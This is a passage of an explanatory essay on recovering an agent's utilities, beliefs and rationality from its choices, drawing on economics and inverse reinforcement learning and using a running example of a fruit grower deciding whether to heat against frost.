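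Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to 3,724 people in three large surveys, including the Dutch one. Only five people fitted expected utility exactly. For the median person's choices to fit, the odds had to be off by a factor of about 3.7 in the Dutch survey, and 3.5 and 3.1 in two American ones. These figures depend on each person's worst round. In a statistical test that allowed for people misreading prices at random, they rejected expected utility for at most 30 percent of people in any survey. The result depended heavily on how large they assumed the misreadings were.

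A different theory of risk may not help much. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) asked 168 students to make 50 choices each among three accounts. Some utility function fitted the choices of 27 students exactly, but expected utility fitted nobody's exactly. On an index of fit where 1 is exact, 63 percent of the students scored above 0.95 for some utility function, 28 percent for one that never favours a clearly worse gamble, and 16 percent for expected utility. For 85 percent of the students, the drop from 1 to the index for never favouring a clearly worse gamble was larger than the further drop to the index for expected utility. The modern version of prospect theory also rules out favouring such gambles, so for most of these students it could explain little that expected utility could not.

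The test is informative only if people who don't maximise expected utility would often fail it. Dembo and colleagues simulated students who chose at random, except that they avoided clearly worse gambles. More than 80 percent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility when there were two accounts, but just over 20 percent did when there were three. In the frost example, a grower who decides by coin toss on two evenings with different chances of frost has a 3/4 chance of looking like an exact maximiser, because only one of the four possible patterns of choices is contradictory. With ten such evenings, 11 of the 1,024 patterns are consistent, so the chance falls to about 1 percent.

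### Comparing choices with outcomes

A grower who often ignores the forecast may fail these tests even if the effort saved makes ignoring it worthwhile. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test of whether any cost of attention could explain an agent's choices. To use it, the observer needs to know what happened on each occasion as well as what the agent did.

The test has two conditions. First, the agent must not be able to do better by always replacing one action with another. If c is 0.2, frost must come on at least 20 percent of the evenings when the heaters are on and at most 20 percent of those when they are off. Second, the agent must not be able to gain by moving its attention from one problem to another.

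Suppose the chance of frost is 0.1 each evening and a night's heating always costs 0.2. The crop is worth 1 in the first year and 3 in the second. In the first year the grower follows the weather closely and heats only on frosty nights, for an average loss of 0.02 a night. In the second year the grower pays no attention to the weather and heats every night, for a loss of 0.2. Both years satisfy the first condition. But if the grower had ignored the weather and never heated in the first year, then followed the weather closely in the second, the average losses would have been 0.1 and 0.02. That is a total of 0.12 instead of 0.22, for the same total attention, so no cost of attention can explain what the grower did.

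Caplin and Dean proved that if choices meet both conditions, some cost of attention explains them. William Hoiles and colleagues applied a test of this kind to YouTube comments and found that the behaviour of most groups of users was consistent with rational inattention. This doesn't show that the users weighed the cost of attention, since other processes could produce the same comments.

Records of outcomes can also reveal mistaken beliefs. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) gives the example of an employer who hires fewer people from one of two groups, although half of the recruits from each group would succeed. The employer may underestimate that group or may dislike hiring from it. Suppose any employer loses 1 from a failure. A mistaken employer who gains 1 from a success but puts its chance at 0.4 expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from hiring, and so doesn't hire. A prejudiced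 employer who correctly puts the chance at 0.5 but values a success at only 0.6 doesn't hire either, because the expected gain is again 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

A subsidy of 0.45 for each successful recruit distinguishes the mistaken employer from the prejudiced one. It is worth 0.18 to the mistaken employer, who still doesn't hire, and 0.225 to the prejudiced one, who now does. Duraj proved that choices from enough different sets of options, combined with outcomes, can reveal both what an agent believes and whether those beliefs are right, provided the agent's private information doesn't depend on the options it faces. The test of Burger King's beliefs instead used variation in its rival's circumstances.

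### Varying the assumptions

If the observer can't test an assumption, they can vary it over a plausible range and report how the utilities change. Suppose the grower leaves the heaters off when the forecast chance of frost is 0.2 and lights them when it is 0.3. If the grower believes the chance is k times the forecast and thinks the heaters work with probability h, then c is between 0.2kh and 0.3kh. When k and h are both 1, c is between 0.2 and 0.3. If k could be anything from 0.8 to 1.5, and h anything from 0.8 to 1, c could be anything from 0.13 to 0.45. Varying only k or only h would miss the lowest values, which occur when both are low.

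The observer can do the same with the decision rule. If the only records are of evenings when the probability was 0.2, and the grower protected the crop on 27 percent of them, noise scales from 0.02 to 0.1 give values of c from 0.22 to 0.30.

A wide range doesn't always matter. Suppose the observer wants only to conclude that a night's heating costs the grower less than half the crop. If the grower trusts the heaters completely, this conclusion could be wrong only if k were above 1.67, meaning that the grower inflated every forecast by more than two thirds. The observer may be able to rule that out without knowing k exactly.

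The same applies to predictions. If the heaters now go on at a forecast of 0.25, every combination of k and h predicts the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. But after a subsidy worth a tenth of the crop, the heaters would go on at 0.25 − 0.1/(kh), which could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.18. Rawat and Rust, however, cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

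### Predicting choices in a changed environment

The most demanding check is to predict what the agent will do after its environment changes, and then wait for the change. Predicting unseen choices from the same environment is an easier test. Rawat and Rust mention a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes its developers had held back. This shows that the model had not just memorised the other routes, but with enough data the log-probability reward would also pass such a test.

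Daniel McFadden, who developed the economic theory behind softmax choice models, tried the harder test in the 1970s. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, he and his colleagues estimated how commuters weighed time, cost and other features of a journey. They predicted that 6.3 percent of commuters would use BART, and 6.2 percent did. The official forecast was 15 percent. This is good evidence that the estimated utilities applied to a new form of transport, although errors about different groups of commuters can cancel out in a total. Commuters can learn times and fares fairly easily, so their beliefs were less of a problem than the grower's.

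Rawat and Rust describe a similar test by Fu and colleagues, in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. One method had learned a reward that depended on how the original body moved, and the robot failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method learned the reward and a shaping term separately and kept only the reward, which the robot could use to learn to crawl. In theory, the method is guaranteed to separate the two only if the effects of actions are certain and the reward depends on the state alone. The test was about removing shaping, so it gives little evidence of how the method would handle a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs.

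The change also has to be able to expose the error. Suppose the grower's true c is 0.5, but the grower doubles every forecast and the observer estimates 0.25. If the price of the crop halves, heating costs twice as large a share of the crop's value. The observer then expects the heaters to go on at a forecast of 0.5, and they do, because the grower's c is now 1 and the grower doubles 0.5 to 1. The prediction is correct even though the observer still wrongly assumes that the grower takes the forecasts at face value. A heating subsidy would have exposed the error, because it lowers the true c and the estimate by the same amount rather than in the same proportion.

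### Which data can reveal each violation

Changing utilities are hard to distinguish from mistakes. Suppose that in April the grower protects the crop whenever the chance of frost is 0.2, but in May leaves the heaters off whenever it is 0.3. Each month is consistent on its own, so c may have risen. But a smaller set of choices is also easier to fit. When Dembo and colleagues used random halves of each student's choices, the mean index for utility functions that never rank a clearly worse gamble higher rose from 0.875 to 0.908. The observer should therefore check that splitting the record by date improves the fit more than splitting it at random. Even if it does, the grower's beliefs may have changed instead of their utilities.

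| Violation | Effect on the learned utility | Can choices alone show it? | Extra data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's probabilities differ from those assumed | An agent who overestimates a risk seems to dislike the outcome too much | Sometimes, but not if the agent doubles every probability | Stated probabilities, bets, or outcomes combined with varied options |
| The agent's causal model differs from the one assumed | An action the agent doubts looks too costly, and one it wrongly trusts looks enjoyable | Rarely, if the environment stays the same | Answers about what each action would do, or choices after interventions or with new datasets |
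| The agent is not an exact maximiser | Slips may leave no utility function that fits, and steady errors shift the estimate | Often for slips, if the choices are varied enough, but not for many steady errors | Repeated choices, choices made in advance, or records of what the agent looked at |
| The agent's utilities change | The estimate mixes old and new values, or nothing fits | They can show a contradiction, but not its cause | Dates, repeated choices within and between periods, and stated beliefs at each date |

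Two violations can also cancel out. A grower who doubles every forecast but thinks the heaters work only half the time protects the crop when the forecast is at least c, as long as the forecast is no higher than 0.5. An observer who assumes the grower believes the forecast and expects the heaters to work will then estimate c correctly. But if a neighbour convinces the grower that the heaters always work, the grower will start using them at half the previous forecast, while the observer will have expected no change.

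## Recovering beliefs and utilities together

An observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its utilities can try to estimate both from the same choices. This takes extra information or an extra assumption, because different pairs of beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour.

### Two growers with the same record

A grower who doubles every forecast is as likely to protect the crop as one who believes the forecast and has half the c and half the noise scale λ. Suppose the believer has c = 0.25 and λ = 0.05, and the doubler has c = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. If the forecast chance of frost is q, both have log odds of 20q − 5 of protecting the crop. This holds for forecasts up to 0.5, where the doubler becomes certain of frost.

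Halving the second grower's utilities and noise scale together changes none of the choices and makes the trade-off easier to see. Both growers then have a heating cost of 0.25 and a noise scale of 0.05, but the second grower's crop is worth only 0.5. The first grower sees a chance q of losing 1 and the second sees a chance 2q of losing 0.5, so the expected loss is q for both.

The same trade-off exists in any decision under uncertainty. Let p(s) be the perceived probability of state s, and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. The expected utility of a is Σ p(s)u(a, s). Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state and let K = Σ p(s)k(s). Replace

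p(s) with p(s)k(s)/K, and u(a, s) with K u(a, s)/k(s).

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and every product of a probability and a utility stays the same. The agent therefore makes the same choices, whether it maximises exactly or noisily.

### Savage's probabilities and state-dependent utility

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. He proved that someone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they maximise expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. For example, if a person would rather win €100 if there is frost than if a coin lands heads, Savage's theory implies that they think frost is more likely than heads.

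This assumes that €100 is worth the same with or without frost. Suppose frost would also kill the flowers the grower sells, so extra money is worth twice as much to the grower after a frost. A grower who puts the chance of frost at 1/3 is then indifferent between winning €100 if there is frost and winning €100 if there isn't, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. An observer using Savage's theory would conclude that the grower puts the chance at 1/2.

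The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife needs an operation she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage replied that the man could imagine his wife dying and yet being restored to him in good health. That would make it possible to compare the value of money in the two states, but only by asking the man about something that cannot happen.

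One of Savage's axioms requires people to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Edi Karni and other economists objected that the same ranking does not guarantee the same utilities in every state. The flower-selling grower obeys the axiom, because more money is better than less with or without frost. Savage's theorem gives this grower a unique 1/2 probability of frost, but only by using one utility function for all states. A utility function that doubles after a frost predicts the same bets with a 1/3 probability of frost. An observer who compared 1/2 with an official figure of 1/3 would therefore wrongly conclude that the grower exaggerates the risk.

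In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using choices that people would make if the probabilities were different. If the grower imagines that the chance of frost is exactly 1/2, the bet on frost looks better, which reveals that money is worth more after a frost. But the observer has to trust an answer about an imaginary situation.

Another solution compares an agent's choices before and after receiving information. Duraj credits Jay Lu with showing that this comparison can separate beliefs from utilities that depend on the state. It works because an agent who updates by Bayes' rule starts with a belief equal to the average of the beliefs they expect to have afterwards. Suppose tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to put the chance of frost at 0.1 or 0.5, so the grower puts it at 0.3 today. If money is worth twice as much after a frost, the grower bets as if the chance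 were 0.46 today, and 0.18 or 0.67 tomorrow. The last two numbers average 0.42, not 0.46, so the three cannot all be the grower's beliefs. Halving the odds of frost in each case gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.3 is the average of the other two.

Duraj's own method, which can tell a prejudiced employer from a mistaken one, assumes that utilities do not depend on the state.

### Counting unknowns against data

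In a Markov decision process, the choices of a softmax agent reveal only how much better one action is than another in each state:

ln[π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]/λ.

With n states and m actions, the observed choices give n(m − 1) numbers. Rawat and Rust count 1 + n(m − 1) + n²m unknowns, for the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities. For ten states and two actions, the choices give ten numbers, and Rawat and Rust's figure is 211 unknowns. The true figure is 191, because the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1 for each state and action, which leaves 180 free probabilities instead of 200.

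Unknown beliefs account for most of the gap. If the observer knows the beliefs and the discount factor, then given a reference action, the ten numbers determine the other ten rewards. If the observer instead knows all the rewards and the discount factor, 180 probabilities remain unknown. So even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants cannot recover its beliefs without restricting what they can be.

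### Known payoffs

In the one-night frost problem, knowing the payoffs is enough, because the grower starts lighting the heaters at the forecast they take to mean a frost probability of c.

Professional tennis is a more realistic case. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies where players aim their serves. One player serves throughout a service game, which ends when either player has won at least four points and leads by two. The server's payoff is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are, for each direction, the chance that the serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does.

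We can infer little about these beliefs from serve directions alone. Suppose a softmax server with a λ of 0.05 chooses only between left and right, and serves left 60 percent of the time. This player believes that serving left gives a higher chance of winning than serving right, by 0.05 × ln(60/40), or about 0.02. The player could believe the chances are 0.52 and 0.50, or 0.82 and 0.80.

The beliefs could also vary with the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of recent serves. This gives 298 situations and 1,788 probabilities, but Anderson and colleagues typically had only 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players. They therefore used a formula with 32 parameters for the beliefs, plus one for the noise. They fitted these parameters to both the directions the player chose and the outcomes of the serves. The outcomes help to determine the level of the beliefs,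 but they also pull the estimates towards the true probabilities.

The estimated beliefs depended heavily on how far ahead the server was assumed to plan. When Rafael Nadal served to Roger Federer, he won about 79 percent of his service games. If Nadal chose each serve's direction to maximise his chance of winning the whole game, his serves implied beliefs under which he would win only 64 percent. If he considered only the current point, the figure was 81 percent. Anderson and colleagues compared the models for ten pairings of top players, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The model of a server who plans for the whole game did best for one pairing, the current-point model for four, and a model of a server who considers only the current serve for three. A purely statistical description of the serves did best for the other two.

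Anderson and colleagues also estimated the true probabilities from the outcomes and calculated the best serving strategy, which would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent if Djokovic did not adapt. They attribute most of this gap to incorrect beliefs, because a server who knew the true probabilities but thought only about the current point would have done almost as well as one who followed the best strategy.

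Other researchers have found less evidence of mistakes. If a server chooses directions at random and plays optimally, every direction in use should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier studies looked at single points, where the gain from a better serve is small and hard to detect. The gain is larger over a whole service game, where raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62.3 percent.

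The accuracy of the inferred beliefs depends on the assumed payoff. A player who enjoys hitting a certain serve, or avoids one that hurts his shoulder, would appear to misjudge his chances. The data also omit the speed and spin of each serve, and what players privately know about their own health. Anderson and colleagues say the ultimate test would be for players to try the recommended strategies in real matches.

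### Variables that change only beliefs or only payoffs

When the payoffs are unknown, the observer can look for a variable that changes beliefs but not payoffs, or payoffs but not beliefs. In economics, an exclusion restriction is the assumption that a variable has no effect on one of the two. The study of Burger King's expansion relied on one when it used the distance to other McDonald's restaurants.

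A subsidy of known size changes the growers' payoffs but not their beliefs about frost. At a forecast of 0.25, both growers from the start of this section light the heaters on half of all evenings. A subsidy worth 0.1 of the crop for each night of heating raises the log odds of heating by 0.1/λ. The grower who believes the forecast has a λ of 0.05 and now heats on 88 percent of these evenings, while the grower who doubles the forecast has a λ of 0.1 and heats on 73 percent.

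Once the observer knows λ, they can calculate how the forecast affects each grower's beliefs. For both growers, the log odds rise by 2 when the forecast rises by 0.1. Multiplying that 2 by λ shows that the perceived chance of frost rises by 0.1 for the first grower and 0.2 for the second.

This still doesn't reveal the level of the beliefs. A grower who adds 0.1 to every forecast and has c = 0.35 behaves just like one who believes the forecast and has c = 0.25, with or without the subsidy. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know what the grower believes for at least one forecast. For instance, if the grower is sure there will be no frost when the forecast is zero, the log odds on those evenings are −c/λ, which gives c.

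Such an anchor can be weak in practice. For both original growers, −c/λ is −5, so they light the heaters on only about one in 150 such evenings. Softmax and other noise rules differ most in their predictions about rare choices, so the estimate of c would depend heavily on the assumed noise rule.

The exclusion restriction can also fail. If the government announces the subsidy in a leaflet about the dangers of frost, growers may heat more often partly because the leaflet alarmed them. The observer would attribute all the extra heating to the subsidy and so underestimate λ.

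### Choices that change as a deadline approaches

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, recover beliefs and utilities from how choices change over time. They study agents with a final period, such as workers approaching retirement. The agents' payoffs and beliefs stay the same, but the future matters less as the end approaches.

Suppose many similar growers are about to retire. Pruning costs c this year and makes a healthy orchard more likely next year. A healthy orchard gives a crop worth 1 and a damaged one gives nothing. The observer knows that λ is 0.1 and that the discount factor β is 0.9.

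In their final year, the growers gain nothing from pruning, so the log odds of pruning are −c/λ. If 12 percent of them prune, the log odds are −2 and c is 0.2. The year before, 67 percent prune, so the log odds are 0.7. Let Δ be the amount by which the growers think pruning raises the chance of a healthy orchard. Then

(0.9Δ − 0.2)/0.1 = 0.7,

so Δ is 0.3. The final year reveals the cost of pruning, and the year before reveals the growers' beliefs about its benefit.

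An and colleagues also have a method for records that stop before the final period. The log odds in each period contain the same difference in immediate utility, so subtracting one period's log odds from the next period's removes it. The remaining change comes from the shrinking value of the future, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The observer must already know the agent's beliefs about one action in one state. A problem with ten states then requires at least 20 consecutive periods of choices, but 11 are enough if the observer knows the agent's beliefs about one action in every state.

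Such an anchor can be a reasonable assumption. An and colleagues cite a survey by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle in which people's beliefs about how long they would live were wrong at most ages but matched the official statistics at age 68.

The method cannot account for agents who learn or whose tastes change. If the growers are getting older, and pruning therefore lowers their utility by 0.1 in the second-to-last year and 0.2 in the last, the true Δ is 0.19. An observer who assumed that pruning lowered utility by the same amount every year would estimate Δ as 0.3.

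The growers' choices also determine only the product of β and Δ, 0.27, so a β of 0.6 and a Δ of 0.45 would fit equally well. Tsubota's method for learning how people discount the future uses the same kind of change near a known end date, but assumes that their beliefs are accurate. An and colleagues mostly take discounting as known and estimate beliefs, although they can also estimate β if they know the agent's beliefs about one action in every state.

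If there is no final period, choices in a given state do not change over time. An and colleagues then need a second variable that affects utility linearly, such as the price of the crop. The observer must know how this variable changes, and the agent must predict it correctly.

They applied their approach to American survey data on whether married women work. Low-income households overestimated the chance that their incomes would rise, while high-income households overestimated the chance that theirs would fall. According to the model, accurate expectations would make women in low- and middle-income households more likely to work, and women in high-income households less likely. These results assume that beliefs stay fixed, although people might learn about their earnings as they get older.

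### Choices by agents who pay for information

In November 2026, Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, asked what an observer can learn when agents choose how much information to gather. The agent starts with a prior belief about what each option is worth and can pay to find out more. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. If v(j) is the actual value of option j, the agent chooses it with probability

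P(j | v) = P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ) / Σ P⁰(i) exp(v(i)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the softmax rule with an extra weight, P⁰(j), which is how often the agent expects to choose j on average, given its prior. The prior affects the choices only through these weights.

Suppose the grower has no forecast but can study the sky for signs of frost. The grower heats on 80 percent of frosty evenings and 20 percent of mild ones, so the log odds of heating are 1.39 and −1.39. Frost raises the value of heating, relative to not heating, by the value of the crop, which is 1. The difference between the log odds is therefore 1/λ, so λ is 0.36 whatever the grower's prior.

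The prior and c are harder to separate. A grower with a c of 0.5 who expects frost on half of all evenings fits the record perfectly, but so does one with a c of 0.4 who expects it on 39 percent. A subsidy worth 0.1 of the crop would distinguish the two in theory, but the first grower would then heat on 90 percent of frosty evenings and 36 percent of mild ones, and the second on 91 and 37 percent.

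Kristensen and Zhu prove that with enough variation of this sort, an observer can recover the main parts of the agents' payoffs and information costs without knowing their prior. The observer can recover the prior too if the agents have no hidden differences. If they do have hidden differences, this last result fails unless the observer assumes that the prior is close to the true distribution. This is a serious limitation because people nearly always differ in ways that are missing from the data. In the frost example, hidden differences between growers could easily exceed a gap of one percentage point.

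Some agents' choices also reveal almost nothing about their beliefs or utilities. If frost is likely and heating is cheap, a grower may heat every evening without looking at the sky, but growers with many other priors and costs would do the same.

### Joint estimation in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have mostly built algorithms that estimate rewards and beliefs together. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Michael Herman and co-authors use a softmax agent whose policy depends on a reward function and on the transition probabilities the agent believes in. Their algorithm starts with guesses for the reward function, the believed transition probabilities and the true ones. It computes the resulting policy and the likelihood of the recorded actions and next states. It then adjusts all the guesses to increase that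 likelihood, and repeats until the likelihood stops improving.

If the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are related to the true probabilities, the recorded transitions help to determine those beliefs, and the choices can also provide evidence about the world. For example, if every grower in the records protected their trees, this suggests that frost would often kill unprotected ones. Without this assumption or some other restriction, the algorithm could fit the same choices with a low cost of protection instead. Better optimisation would not distinguish the two explanations, because both make the records equally likely.

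Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine avoid this ambiguity in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) by starting with tasks whose rewards they know. They study people who misunderstand how a machine responds to their controls. The observer watches a person attempt several of these tasks, and an algorithm fits the action values Q and the person's believed transition probabilities P together. The Q values must make the person's actions likely under softmax and satisfy the planning equation, with the known rewards as r. Using several tasks rules out beliefs that explain only one of them. The observer can then use the learned beliefs to infer an unknown reward in a new task.

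Reddy and colleagues also used the learned beliefs to help people play Lunar Lander. A program replaced each player's input with one that had the effect the player expected, and this made the players more successful. This suggests that the learned beliefs were useful, though not that they were correct in every detail. The method also assumes that people pursue only the goal they have been given. If someone told to land the craft also tries to save fuel, the algorithm may infer that they misjudge the engine.

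Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior instead of known rewards. Evans and colleagues had also used priors, to infer people's preferences and false beliefs from short walks, but Wei and colleagues wanted a method for problems too large to list every state. Their algorithm maximises the average of

log π(a | s) + w log P(s′ | s, a)

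over the recorded steps. The first term is higher when the reward and beliefs explain the agent's actions. The second is higher when the agent's beliefs P fit what happened next. The weight w represents how accurate the observer thinks the agent's beliefs are.

The algorithm repeats three steps. First, it improves a policy for the current reward and beliefs. Next, it raises the reward along paths that follow the expert's actions and lowers it along paths that follow the policy's actions. Finally, it changes the beliefs so that the expert's actions seem to lead to better states and the policy's actions to worse ones, while keeping the beliefs close to the recorded transitions. Without this constraint, the algorithm could not distinguish an expert who values an outcome highly from one who is too optimistic about reaching it. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces this problem only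 "to some extent".

In the frost example, suppose the record contains 100 evenings with a forecast of 0.25, and frost comes on 25 of them. The heating decisions fit a grower who believes the forecast and a grower who doubles it equally well, so the two are tied if w is 0. The algorithm favours the first grower by about 4 to 1 if w is 0.1, and by about 480,000 to 1 if w is 1. When w is above 0, the ratio keeps growing with more evenings, even if the grower really does double the forecast. The observer therefore becomes more confident without gaining any evidence about what the grower believes.

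This matters less for Wei and colleagues' purpose, which is to train a machine to perform as well as the expert. When w is large, the learned beliefs match the data where there are data and are pessimistic elsewhere, so the policy avoids unfamiliar situations. On simulated robots, it performed better than the leading methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. But good performance doesn't show that the algorithm found the expert's beliefs, since pessimism about unfamiliar situations would help a robot even if the expert wasn't pessimistic about them.

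Kristensen and Zhu cite 2024 work by Chen and co-authors, who allow an agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones and calculate a range of answers that fit the data rather than trying to single out one.

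## Recovering utilities when the agent's rationality is unknown

The methods that recover beliefs and utilities together still assume a decision rule for the agent, usually softmax. Suppose the observer doesn't know that rule either. The grower might maximise exactly, choose noisily, or follow a habit that has nothing to do with the crop, so the observer must use the same choices to infer both what the grower wants and how well the grower pursues it.

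In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that choices alone cannot separate an agent's utilities from its rationality. They also argued that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, which is more surprising and harder to establish.

### Planners and rewards

A planner is a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). It contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. For example, if a grower trusts the forecast, their planner turns c = 0.25 into the policy of heating when the forecast is 0.25 or higher. A grower who doubles every forecast has a different planner, which turns c = 0.5 into the same policy. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

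For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, for example the planner that returns that policy for every reward function. So if the planner is unknown, the policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

The observer in this proof has the best possible data because it sees the agent's choice in every situation the agent could face. A second environment can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it doesn't help here, because if the observer learns what the grower does after a subsidy, the planner can include that behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result with David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be.

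### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Suppose the grower heats exactly when the forecast chance of frost is at least 0.25. An engineer then builds a heater controller that maximises whatever reward function the observer infers. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, and the table compares them with the ordinary explanation.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What the controller would do |
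|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Picks the best option | The crop's value, minus 0.25 for heating | Heat at 0.25 and above |
| Indifferent | Follows the routine whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the routine, 0 otherwise | Heat at 0.25 and above |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the routine, 0 otherwise | Heat only below 0.25 |

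Under the greedy explanation, nothing the grower does is a mistake, so the controller copies the grower. This would be harmful if the grower had been halving every forecast, because the controller would copy that mistake too.

The ordinary explanation also fits the grower's choices if both signs are reversed. The grower then wants to lose the crop and waste fuel, but always picks the option that serves those wishes worst. A controller that served these supposed wishes would run the heaters on mild evenings and switch them off before a frost.

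### How much a wrong reward can cost

A policy's regret is the most reward the agent could have expected minus the reward it can expect from that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from work by Tom Everitt and co-authors on machines that receive corrupted information about their rewards. Whatever policy the controller follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

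To see why, compare R with −R. Let V be the controller's expected reward under R, and let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest expected rewards that any policy could get under R. The controller's regret is V_max − V if R is correct, and V − V_min if −R is correct. These add up to V_max − V_min, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them is at least half that size.

Suppose heating and not heating tonight each have an unknown reward between −1 and 1. A controller that always heats could get 2 less than the better choice would give, if heating has a reward of −1 and not heating has a reward of 1. A controller that tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average. Without any assumption about the planner, the observer can't guarantee a smaller average loss than the coin toss does, even after years of watching the grower.

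This is a worst case and doesn't show that a large loss is likely. One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) also thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the argument about simplicity was the main new contribution.

### Why simplicity may not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

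Suppose the simplest pair that fits the grower's policy takes 10,000 bits to write down. A program can get the policy from this pair by applying the planner to the reward, which might add 20 bits. Turning the policy into any one of the degenerate pairs might add 30 more. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most 10,050 bits, so it is one of the simplest explanations available.

If the pair we would recognise as correct takes 10,100 bits, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would favour the degenerate pair by at least 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. More observations would not change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

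Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures, such as a grower who is indifferent on even dates and greedy on odd ones.

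### Where the argument is informal

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the correct pair is the single symbol 0 and the program for every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps of their argument have short programs, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

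They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases requires a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The correct pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The NeurIPS reviewer at first found the assumption strong and unjustified, but accepted it after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply.

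The argument still has a gap, because the correct pair can be very complex without being more complex than the policy. Perhaps people behave as they do because their brains contain something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. The shortest program for the grower's policy might then apply the correct planner to the correct reward. If so, the correct pair is itself the 10,000-bit one, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they have to be built from it.

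A parallel argument would seem to cast doubt on physics too. A "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe also fits the data, yet few physicists worry that choosing the simplest theory will lead them to it. One difference is the purpose of the explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, so a physicist could use either. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we may attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict what they will do, and then it matters a great deal whether the grower wants the crop to live or die.

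Even if the correct pair of planner and reward is the simplest, its reversed version is only a few bits longer. If the two minus signs that reverse it take ten bits, the prior odds against the reversed pair are about 1,000 to 1, and further observation doesn't change them. The brain may also have no separate parts that correspond to a planner and a reward. The observer would then have to decide which parts of the brain's process to respect and which to correct.

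### What ordinary knowledge rules out

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. According to *Normative assumptions*, almost everyone regards the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices as a bias rather than a reflection of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

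An observer with ordinary background knowledge is therefore much better placed to recover the reward than the observer in the theorem. Assuming that the grower prefers a full crop to a lost one rules out the zero reward and the reversed rewards. Another NeurIPS reviewer made the similar practical point that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward.

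The remaining explanations are less absurd, so ordinary knowledge is less help in ruling them out. A grower who believes the forecast and has a c of 0.25 is as plausible as one who doubles it and has a c of 0.5. To choose between them, the observer needs a more specific assumption, which may be wrong.

One candidate assumption is that the agent is close to optimal. This excludes the reversed explanations, in which the grower always chooses the worst option. It doesn't exclude the other two degenerate explanations, because a grower who wants nothing, or who wants only to follow the routine, is already acting optimally.

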